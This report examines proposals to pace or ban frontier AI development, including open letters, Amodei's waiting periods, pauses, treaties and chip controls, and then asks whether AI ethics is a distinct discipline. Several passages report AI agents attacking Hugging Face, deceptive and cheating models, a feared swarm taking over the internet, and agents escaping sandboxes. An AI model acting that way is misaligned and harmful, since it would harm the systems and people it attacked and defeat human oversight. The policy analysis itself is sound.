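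Resilience helps no matter who built the AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. But organisations become resilient partly by learning from attacks they have survived, which would be impossible after extinction. The point about slow adoption is also least reassuring for AI research, because the lab that built a new model can use it the same day, while a hospital may take years to adopt it.

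Others would change what researchers aim for. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people mean such different things by "AGI" that they seem to agree when they don't. They also argue that the promise of a system that can do everything lets researchers put off deciding what it is for. They want more specific and more varied goals, chosen with the help of a wider range of people. For instance, a team that wants to help deaf people follow conversations can ask deaf people whether it has succeeded.

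This is good advice for universities and funding agencies. It would have less effect on the frontier labs, which could develop the same systems under another name. A company that trained ever more capable programming agents would create most of the same dangers even if nobody there mentioned AGI.

### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

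*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. By a rough tally that Mowshowitz quotes, the first day's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those are small minorities, though people who didn't sign may have been busy or cautious rather than opposed.

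The signatories want these tools because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. If so, promises to slow down won't hold without penalties. But a lab that fears its own AI may prefer to slow down as long as its rivals do too, so it may only need reassurance that they will. Both penalties and reassurance require a way to check whether labs have slowed down.

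Anthropic suggested in June that agreements on nuclear missiles could serve as a loose model for a slowdown, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could probably tell whether a large data centre was training a new AI system if they had access to its records. They would find it much harder to tell whether researchers were discovering better methods through small experiments. A slowdown that outsiders can verify may therefore cover only part of the research.

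Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), thinks the statement is too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares says that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger wording, but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign. The 2015 open letter had attracted signatures in the same way.

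### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei argued that companies should start slowing down now, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Besides proposing embedded evaluators, he suggested that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and that their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Labs would need government help, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.

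Amodei's November sequel proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without human involvement or understanding. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would also block the training or deployment of more capable models whose safety had not improved to match.

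Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days and exempted safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would double their speed, they get half as much done during the wait as they could have, so they lose half of it. In general, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/m) days, where m is how many times faster research goes with the new model. The wait also limits how often in a year a new model can help to build its successor:

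| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per model if it makes research a fifth faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Delay per model if it doubles the speed of research | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Most times a year that a new model can help build the next | 26 | 6 | 4 |

The rule would slow research very little while each model speeds it up only slightly, and would matter most if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly. If an AI could design and train its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would reduce the number of generations from about 365 a year to six. A 14-day wait would still allow 26, enough for a great deal to go wrong.

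Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait for each new model so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if Anthropic would lose control after six more generations, the waits would gain humanity at most 84 days. Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain "an extra year or two", but at 14 days per model, Anthropic would have to build at least 26 models to gain one year. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

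Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He wants the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. But American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped alone, the others would soon reach the same point. Stopping would gain much more time only if it shocked governments into acting. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors have proposed slowing everyone down, so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade rather than a year.

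Amodei's rule also has loopholes. A company could improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". It could also describe its work as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed a different limit, under which no AI could improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. An engineer who approves a thousand changes a day isn't really checking them. A limit set in days is cruder than an approval requirement but easier to enforce.

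Some critics question Amodei's motives. Karpf believes he is sincere, but argues that all his September proposals benefit Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic's leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve a company's interests. To Vima reports that he fears this could lead to a ban on open-source models, which are much cheaper for other organisations to use and build on.

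This accusation doesn't fit the speed limit well, because the company in the lead would probably have to wait most often while its rivals caught up. It is a more reasonable objection to freezing capabilities at a fixed level, which could preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf also expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier pledge supports him, but that is a reason to put the speed limit into law rather than reject it.

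### Was 2023 too early for a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Bengio and Musk, wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No leading lab stopped, and less than four months later Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. In May the heads of three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit anyone to slowing down.

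Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that the main danger begins once AI becomes smarter than people, and that a lab might pass a critical threshold without noticing. Ben Goertzel thought the letter asked for too much. He argued that large language models would not become AGIs, and that people should save social pressure against research for things like bioweapons and nuclear arms. His argument about language models is less reassuring now that they help to build their successors, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

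Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks slowing down would be useful now because current models can deceive and cheat, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

He is right that nobody could have studied a swarm of deceptive agents before one existed. AI also helps with alignment research now, so six extra months would probably achieve more than they would have in 2023. But the letter's signatories also wanted regulators and a way to track large amounts of computing power, and neither depended on having stronger models. Three years later, employees of the labs wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. Governments could have started building those tools in 2023 without a pause, so the lack of them is a stronger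 argument for having acted on the letter's other requests than for having paused.

Amodei's argument also has no obvious stopping point. The next model will nearly always teach researchers more than the current one, so someone could keep making the argument until it is too late to stop. At some point the danger of building the next model must outweigh what people would learn from it. Amodei wants to gain time before models reach "critical levels of capability", but if he is right about what a swarm could do within 6 to 12 months, there may not be much time left to gain.

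### Pausing the largest training runs

At a *New York Times* conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold and let labs keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

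In September the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Senator Bernie Sanders's demand for an immediate halt by asking "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Hendrycks's answer is that labs could use the time to make their existing models more reliable, fix the flaws that let users get around their safeguards, and help protect critical infrastructure. An indefinite pause also needs conditions for ending it, because if AGI could prevent many deaths, a permanent pause would result in far more deaths than a short one.

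Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is an exaggeration at present, because governments can inspect large data centres without spying on ordinary people. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are visible from space. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which relies on machines from one Dutch company.

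But Miotti also expects better algorithms and chips to make monitoring harder, perhaps impossible within a few years. If the number of chips needed to train a model fell by two-thirds each year, one that needs 100,000 today would need about 1,200 in four years and about 140 in six. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller computers, or governments would have to restrict research into efficiency. So Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

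### Would China stop too?

Trump opposes a slowdown because of China and has attacked Anthropic, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026). Many others share his fear of China. Amodei would support a pause only if China paused too. He thinks the chances of that are "very low", but that "we should try", according to *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026). He estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If so, a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up at least half of its lead.

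Few supporters of a pause, however, want the United States to pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. It estimates that more modest safety rules would affect the race by only 1–2%. *America First* suggests that slowing American labs might also slow open models developed elsewhere, which would preserve the American lead, but it admits this is speculation.

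AI companies have good commercial reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI, a company that sells to AI developers, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Still, the fear of losing the race would be justified if the winner could control what it built, because an authoritarian government with an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one. The case for trying to win therefore depends on alignment succeeding in time, while the case for a treaty depends on each side being able to detect cheating. The two governments have at least begun to cooperate. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting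 AI incidents.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. About 50,000 people signed within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no minimum period and did not extend to systems only slightly more capable than existing ones. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* reports that only 5% of Americans in a poll by the institute favoured rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI.

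Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that governments would have to build it together in an approved institution. He thought this was the worst possible way to build it, because governments already have armies and police and would then also control the most powerful technology ever made.

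Scientists can sometimes find out whether something is safe without building it. Before the first nuclear test, physicists who worried that it might ignite the atmosphere could estimate the danger because they knew from theory what to calculate. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. Unless someone develops one, or experiments on weaker systems turn out to be enough, the prohibition could become permanent or lead to the government project that Ball fears.

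Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty whose members would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence gathering to stop anyone else from building it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that Britain should go first. A British ban might help start a coalition, but on its own it would mostly lead companies to do the work elsewhere.

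Miotti compares the treaty to the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Yet the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one to nine. The world has survived that spread, but it might not survive a single failure to stop a superintelligence. Governments also can't know in advance which training run will produce one, so they would have to ban something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, and that ban could look much like Hendrycks's pause.

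### Building tools instead of AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, would stop before AGI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build AI tools that lack at least one of the three. Such tools could include an extremely capable program that only designs proteins, or a useful general assistant that doesn't act on its own. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* supports redirection by noting that the benefits AI has already brought didn't require superintelligence. That is true, but it doesn't show that tools could also deliver the cures people hope to get from AGI.

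The hardest part would be keeping a general tool from becoming an agent. Anyone with a capable chatbot can write a short program that carries out its suggestions, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) therefore proposes controlling the hardware, using chips that work only in approved places, connect only to approved chips, or stop unless someone keeps renewing their licence.

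Such chips would make limits much easier to enforce without watching everyone who uses a computer, but they would also give enormous power to whoever issued the licences. China is unlikely to rely on chips that the United States could switch off, so the two countries would have to share control of the system or build separate systems and inspect each other's.

### Shutting down the frontier

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest controls. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because training doesn't let developers choose the goals an AI ends up with. They want an international authority to monitor all large collections of AI chips, and they suggest that the threshold could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods.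 If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, they would support destroying the data centre by force.

Hodak's objection applies fully to the ban on research, because nine chips fit in a garage. The ban would also raise John McCarthy's question about who has the authority to forbid scientific work. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that Wiener worried about. Yudkowsky and Soares accept these dangers because they think the alternative is almost certain extinction. If they are right, even a substantial risk of war would be worth taking. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would have to ask whether enforcing the ban might be more dangerous than the research.

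## Is AI ethics a distinct discipline?

Whether to slow or stop AGI research is partly a moral question, so a government might ask AI ethicists to help answer it. That makes sense only if they know something about the question that other people don't. Broadly defined, AI ethics is the study of all moral questions about AI, including AGI. People in the field disagree about whether it is a distinct discipline or just a label for work that belongs to other disciplines.

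People who disagree about whether AI ethics is a distinct discipline are often arguing about three separate questions: whether AI raises new moral problems, whether those problems call for special methods, and whether the field has its own institutions, such as journals, degrees and professional bodies. Medical ethics, for example, has all of these institutions, although people argued about lying, killing and consent long before hospitals existed.

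### The dispute over computer ethics

Philosophers had much the same argument about computers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers let people do things for which they have no rules, which he called a policy vacuum. Often there is also a conceptual vacuum, in which people don't know how to think about the thing they want rules for. To protect computer programs, lawyers had to decide whether a program was the expression of an idea, which copyright covers, or a process, which patents cover. Stealing an office computer, by contrast, raises no problem in computer ethics, because everybody already knows that stealing is wrong.

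Moor expected such vacuums to keep appearing, because people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. He therefore thought computers would spread into most activities and change some of them. For example, in the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. How well computers count votes then mattered less than whether an election is fair if some people know the result before they vote. Moor concluded that computer ethics was "a discipline in its own right".

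His argument shows that there was work to do, but not that the work needed a new discipline. Johnson (2001) points out in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* that cloning and organ transplants also gave people choices for which they had no rules. People can also fill such a vacuum, as they did when they decided that programmers could own software.

Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, tried to make a stronger case. He thought a separate field needs its own subject, so he looked for moral problems that could not have arisen without computers. He counted a problem as unique to computing if there was no good analogy with another kind of machine that would let people carry over their moral intuitions.

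One of his examples is a hospital computer system in Washington that broke down on 19 September 1989 because it counted the days since the start of 1900 and could not store a number above 32,767. A car's mileage counter also runs out of digits, but the engine and brakes keep working when the counter returns to zero. Another example is a programmer who steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts. This comes to $6,000 a year, yet no customer loses an amount worth worrying about.

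Neither example is convincing. The hospital's breakdown had an unusual cause, but careless design that endangers patients is a familiar wrong. The theft does have an analogy, because a garage owner could rig a mechanical petrol pump to cheat every customer of a few drops. Maner's case of software piracy is a better example, since the thief gets a perfect copy and the owner still has the original.

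Johnson would call piracy a new species of a traditional moral issue, because it is a dispute about property, but the property has features that nothing had before. She doesn't think people can apply the old rules mechanically. For example, websites put cookies on visitors' computers, which are small files that let a site recognise a computer later. This might be like a shop asking for a postcode or like a shop filming its customers, and the choice of comparison nearly settles whether the practice is acceptable. Johnson adds that if people always copied existing rules, they would be assuming that those rules were already ideal.

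Even if Maner had found a unique problem, that would not have settled whether computer ethics was a separate discipline. In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) argue that studying a unique topic does not make a discipline unique. Environmental ethics shares some subjects, such as the value of life, with other fields, but may differ from them in its methods or aims. Kenneth Himma also separated the two issues in *The relationship between the uniqueness of computer ethics and its independence* (2003). In *Foundational issues in information ethics* (2007), he took it as well known that the field was independent, with its own journals and yearly conferences, before asking whether it was unique.

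Himma distinguishes four claims that people might be making when they call computer ethics unique:

- Ordinary moral concepts, such as "obligatory" and "permissible", cannot describe some acts involving computers.
- Existing ethical theories cannot resolve some of the problems, even in the hands of a perfectly intelligent observer.
- The analogies that help people apply those theories elsewhere do not work for computers.
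- Computers have moral properties that no other lifeless artefact has, such as moral standing.

He rejects the first almost immediately. The third is the most plausible for AGI. People have compared building AGI to heart surgery, a drug trial, the first nuclear test and having a child, but each comparison fails in an important way. For example, a surgeon can ask the patient's permission, and a bomb has no goals. The fourth would be true of a machine that could suffer. But neither claim implies that people need a new ethical theory. They may just have to apply the old ones without a close precedent.

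The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* records that computer ethics later gained university courses, research professorships, conferences and journals. The field did so without settling the argument about uniqueness. Maner himself admitted that after twenty years it had not assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues".

### Which problems belong to AI ethics?

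In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vincent Müller proposed that a problem belongs to AI ethics only if "we do not readily know what the right thing to do is". Theft using AI fails this test, just as Moor's burglar falls outside computer ethics, but the question of whether killing with AI is ever permissible passes. The 2026 revision keeps the test and also separates ethics from technical safety. On this view, keeping an AI agent inside its sandbox is an engineering problem, while whether anyone may train an agent that could escape is an ethical one.

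The test stops the field from becoming a list of bad things people do with computers. But it also implies that a problem leaves AI ethics once it is solved, whereas smallpox is still a medical subject even though doctors have eradicated it. The test also depends on whose knowledge counts. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, then obviously nobody should build it with present methods, and the only open problem is how to stop people from doing so. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% faces a real moral question. Müller could reply that a question stays open as long as informed people disagree about it.

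Lambrecht and Moreno define AI ethics more broadly. They include any research question that is novel or that applies existing ethics to a matter AI has made more important. The field therefore doesn't need the unique problems that Maner was looking for. Whether a school may spy on its pupils is an old question, but it would qualify if AI made it cheap to watch all of them all day.

It is hard to say how much extra importance is enough. AI has raised the stakes of disputes over electricity prices and Taiwan's chip factories, yet hardly anyone would consult an AI ethicist about them. Lambrecht and Moreno blame the lack of a definition for six problems, including the dilution of the field. If people read the second half of their definition loosely, it would dilute the field further.

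In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) sorts problems into exacerbated, renewed and unprecedented ones. Cheap surveillance makes an old threat to privacy worse. When a machine that learns harms someone, the old question of who is to blame returns in a new form. Building something more capable than any person at nearly everything may have no precedent. These categories show that there is no single answer to whether AI's moral problems are new. They don't mark where AI ethics ends, since other technologies can also make old problems worse. The University of Oxford's *Is AI Ethics Special?* similarly describes some challenges as distinctive to AI without insisting that they are unique.

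### Is it only an amalgam?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that AI ethics is a mixture of philosophy, law, computer science and social science, united only by an interest in the same machines. The organisers of an event at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked whether the field might "merely rehash" dilemmas that older fields had already addressed.

Computer ethics had its own sceptics. In 1981 Donn Parker asked people to vote on what was ethical in a series of cases, and took their disagreement as evidence that computer ethics did not exist. Floridi and Sanders reply that, by the same reasoning, surveying both teams' supporters before a cricket match would prove that neither side could win.

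Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), gives the sceptic better evidence. He argues that people who say they work on AI ethics are doing three different jobs:

| Kind of work | What people try to find out | Expertise they need |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and AI | Whether a system's tasks and goals fit moral commitments that people already have | Law, moral and political philosophy, and a basic grasp of AI |
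| Ethics in AI | How to build a system that reflects such commitments | AI and management, and enough ethics to work with philosophers |
| Ethics of AI | How a system and the setting in which people use it change each other | Applied ethics, philosophy of technology, social science, and a fuller understanding of AI |

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows why the first two jobs differ. Its maker called the program fair because a given score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to have received high scores. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can satisfy both standards. An engineer can design a program to meet either standard, but choosing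 between them takes a moral argument.

Ratti illustrates the third job with an algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much was spent on their treatment. This made Black patients look healthier than equally sick white patients, because people with poor access to health care spend less on it. A programmer could have studied the code without noticing the problem, because finding it required knowing how American health care works.

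Ratti concludes that no AI ethicist can reasonably claim to cover all three kinds of work. This supports the sceptic's view that the field has no single method. But medicine also draws on chemistry, anatomy and statistics, and it is still considered one discipline because doctors need all of them to treat patients. AI ethics could be a single discipline in the same way if answering some important questions requires combining its parts.

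### Why medical principles transfer badly

AI ethicists could borrow methods from bioethics instead of inventing their own, since bioethicists also had to deal with new powers that existing rules didn't cover. Bioethicists often rely on four principles: respecting people's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Many AI guidelines from companies and governments follow this model.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have long-established professional standards of conduct and tested ways of turning principles into everyday decisions, and they can lose the right to practise for serious misconduct. An engineer at a frontier lab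 has no patients, needs no licence, and owes her clearest duties to her employer.

Ratti agrees that building AI is not much like practising medicine, but he doesn't think the principles depend on the resemblance. The philosophers who formulated them drew on what they called "common morality", which applies to everyone and so to people who build AI. He also defends the principles against the complaint that they are too vague to follow. He says people are supposed to weigh the principles against one another, and each community has to derive more specific rules from them, as legislators do from a constitution.

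This answers the charge that the principles are irrelevant to AI or meaningless, but not Mittelstadt's worry about enforcement. If principles need a community to turn them into rules, they will achieve little in an industry that has no community able to do it. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because its competitors had made no such promise, but a surgeon who stopped asking patients for consent could not excuse himself by saying that a rival hospital had stopped too.

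Paula Boddington and Thomas Grote debate how AI ethics compares with older fields of ethics in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Boddington argues that older fields, including medical and animal ethics, offer useful resources and can help people see what makes AI's problems especially difficult. Grote doubts that bioethics can offer much guidance on method, because he thinks ethical issues in AI have a different structure.

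Wolpe, in *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*, describes a difference between bioethics and AI ethics. Most people face the issues that bioethicists study only at particular moments, such as an operation or a death in the family, when a doctor can stop and ask for consent. Someone whose work, news and friendships all involve AI has no comparable moment to agree or refuse.

Boddington's view works well for some questions about AGI. LaChat used the codes for medical experiments to ask whether creating an artificial person would wrong it, and people who study animals know something about judging whether a very different kind of mind can suffer. Grote's doubts are more justified for the risk of catastrophe, where nobody can ask each person for consent as a doctor asks a patient.

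### May anyone build AGI?

Most of these criteria count the permissibility of building AGI as a problem for the field, though for different reasons:

| Whose criterion | Does the question belong? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moor | Yes | There are few rules about who may build AGI, and people disagree about what it is |
| Maner | Partly | A nuclear test is a fair analogy for endangering everyone, but no other kind of machine could pursue goals of its own |
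| Johnson | Yes, as a new species of an old issue | It concerns harm, risk and consent |
| Müller | Yes, while the answer is unclear | Informed people disagree about it |
| Lambrecht and Moreno | Yes | Even if the question of imposing risks on others is old, AI has made it more important |
| Floridi | Yes, in all three categories | AGI could worsen inequality, blur responsibility and create a new kind of mind |
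| Ratti | Yes, as "ethics and AI" | It concerns whether the goal of the research is acceptable |

Maner's test makes it too easy for a problem to count as unique, because he accepts analogies only with other machines. An engineered virus that spreads by itself may be a better comparison for an escaped AI than any machine. So a problem could pass his test merely because its closest analogy isn't a machine.

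The reasons behind the verdicts matter more than the verdicts themselves, because they suggest different experts for the work. If Johnson is right, much of it belongs to people who already understand risk and consent. Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory is not about AI, but it helps explain why good odds may not be enough to justify AGI research. If AGI is as unprecedented as Floridi's third category suggests, experience with older technologies will be a less reliable guide.

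Ratti's division of labour fits AGI research badly. He thinks people who do "ethics and AI" need only a basic grasp of the technology. That may be enough to discuss whether someone has a right to know why a bank refused a loan. But whether it is permissible to build AGI depends greatly on the probability of catastrophe, and a philosopher who cannot follow the evidence on alignment has little basis for choosing between estimates of 10% and one in a million. An engineer who could measure the risk exactly would still need a moral argument about how much risk is acceptable and who has to agree to it.

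The best argument for treating AI ethics as a field, even though it borrows most of its methods, is that it gives people who can estimate a risk a reason to work with people who can say when a risk is justified. This argument would be weaker if the two groups mostly worked separately, as researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have tended to do.

### Training and expertise

Whether AI ethics is a distinct discipline affects what universities should teach. Harvard's "embedded ethics" programme has students consider the ethical implications of algorithms in the same computer science courses where they learn to write them. This prepares future engineers well for "ethics in AI", because they get used to looking for biased data. But students who only study ethics this way may learn to ask how to build a system well and never whether to build it. A philosophy degree has the opposite weakness, since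 students can finish it without knowing how AI models are trained.

The answer also affects whom governments should consult. The title "AI ethicist" does not yet indicate a definite skill. Someone who has spent ten years on the fairness of hiring software may know less about AGI than a specialist in nuclear accidents. A government that wants advice on AGI would do better to specify the knowledge it needs, such as alignment, risk or international law, than to choose advisers by title.

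AI ethics could be defined as a code of conduct for professionals. Donald Gotterbarn proposed this for computer ethics, arguing that it should cover only what individual computer professionals can control. Floridi and Sanders object that problems such as privacy affect nearly everyone, not just the people who write software. The same is true of AGI. A code might help an engineer decide whether to work on a dangerous model, but it would not help the public decide whether to allow it.

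Even with better training, ethicists would not be entitled to decide for everyone else. Moral theory can expose a bad argument for taking a risk, so the philosopher Robert Fullinwider understated its value when he joked that it has about as much to do with moral life as fluid mechanics has to do with milking a cow. But even an excellent ethicist cannot consent to the risk on behalf of the people who would bear it.

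### Funding and ethics washing

Interdisciplinary funding proposals are easy to reject. Philosophers reviewing a proposal on the ethics of training methods may find it too technical, while computer scientists may find it not technical enough. Separate funding for AI ethics would solve this problem, but it would also create a group of people whose careers depend on finding more ethical problems in AI.

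AI ethics has grown quickly and has many of the institutions of a discipline, but it has less of the shared knowledge that those institutions are supposed to pass on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first conference on AI ethics took place in 2012, and people have probably published more on the subject since early 2020 than in all previous years. Philosophy journals that used to ignore computing now accept papers on it, and *American Philosophical Quarterly* planned three special issues on AI ethics, according to the University of Illinois Press. But the field probably still lacks a well-established scope, method or set of canonical works, according to the encyclopedia.

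Vague boundaries also make ethics washing easier. A lab could publish a list of principles, pay someone to stop its chatbot from insulting people, and call the result ethical AI, while nobody on its staff was responsible for asking whether it should build its next model. Lambrecht and Moreno list ethics washing and lobbying among the problems that a definition could help with. By Müller's test, for instance, a company that merely refrains from fraud deserves no credit for solving an ethical problem.

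But companies can ignore their ethicists however the field is defined. Ratti notes that people who do ethics inside a company have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that might reduce profits. Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team in 2020. She said she was fired, while Google said she had resigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that large AI companies typically had an ethics or safety committee, but that most of these disappeared in the 2020s.

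AI ethicists could resist such pressure better if they belonged to a profession with power of its own. A doctor whose hospital orders her to do something unethical can reply that she would lose her licence, and any doctor hired to replace her would face the same penalty. An AI ethicist who objects to a training run has no such protection. The field has a professional association, but a company that ignores or replaces its ethicists loses at most some of its reputation. Only a law requiring approval from them or another independent body would give their objections the same force as a doctor's.
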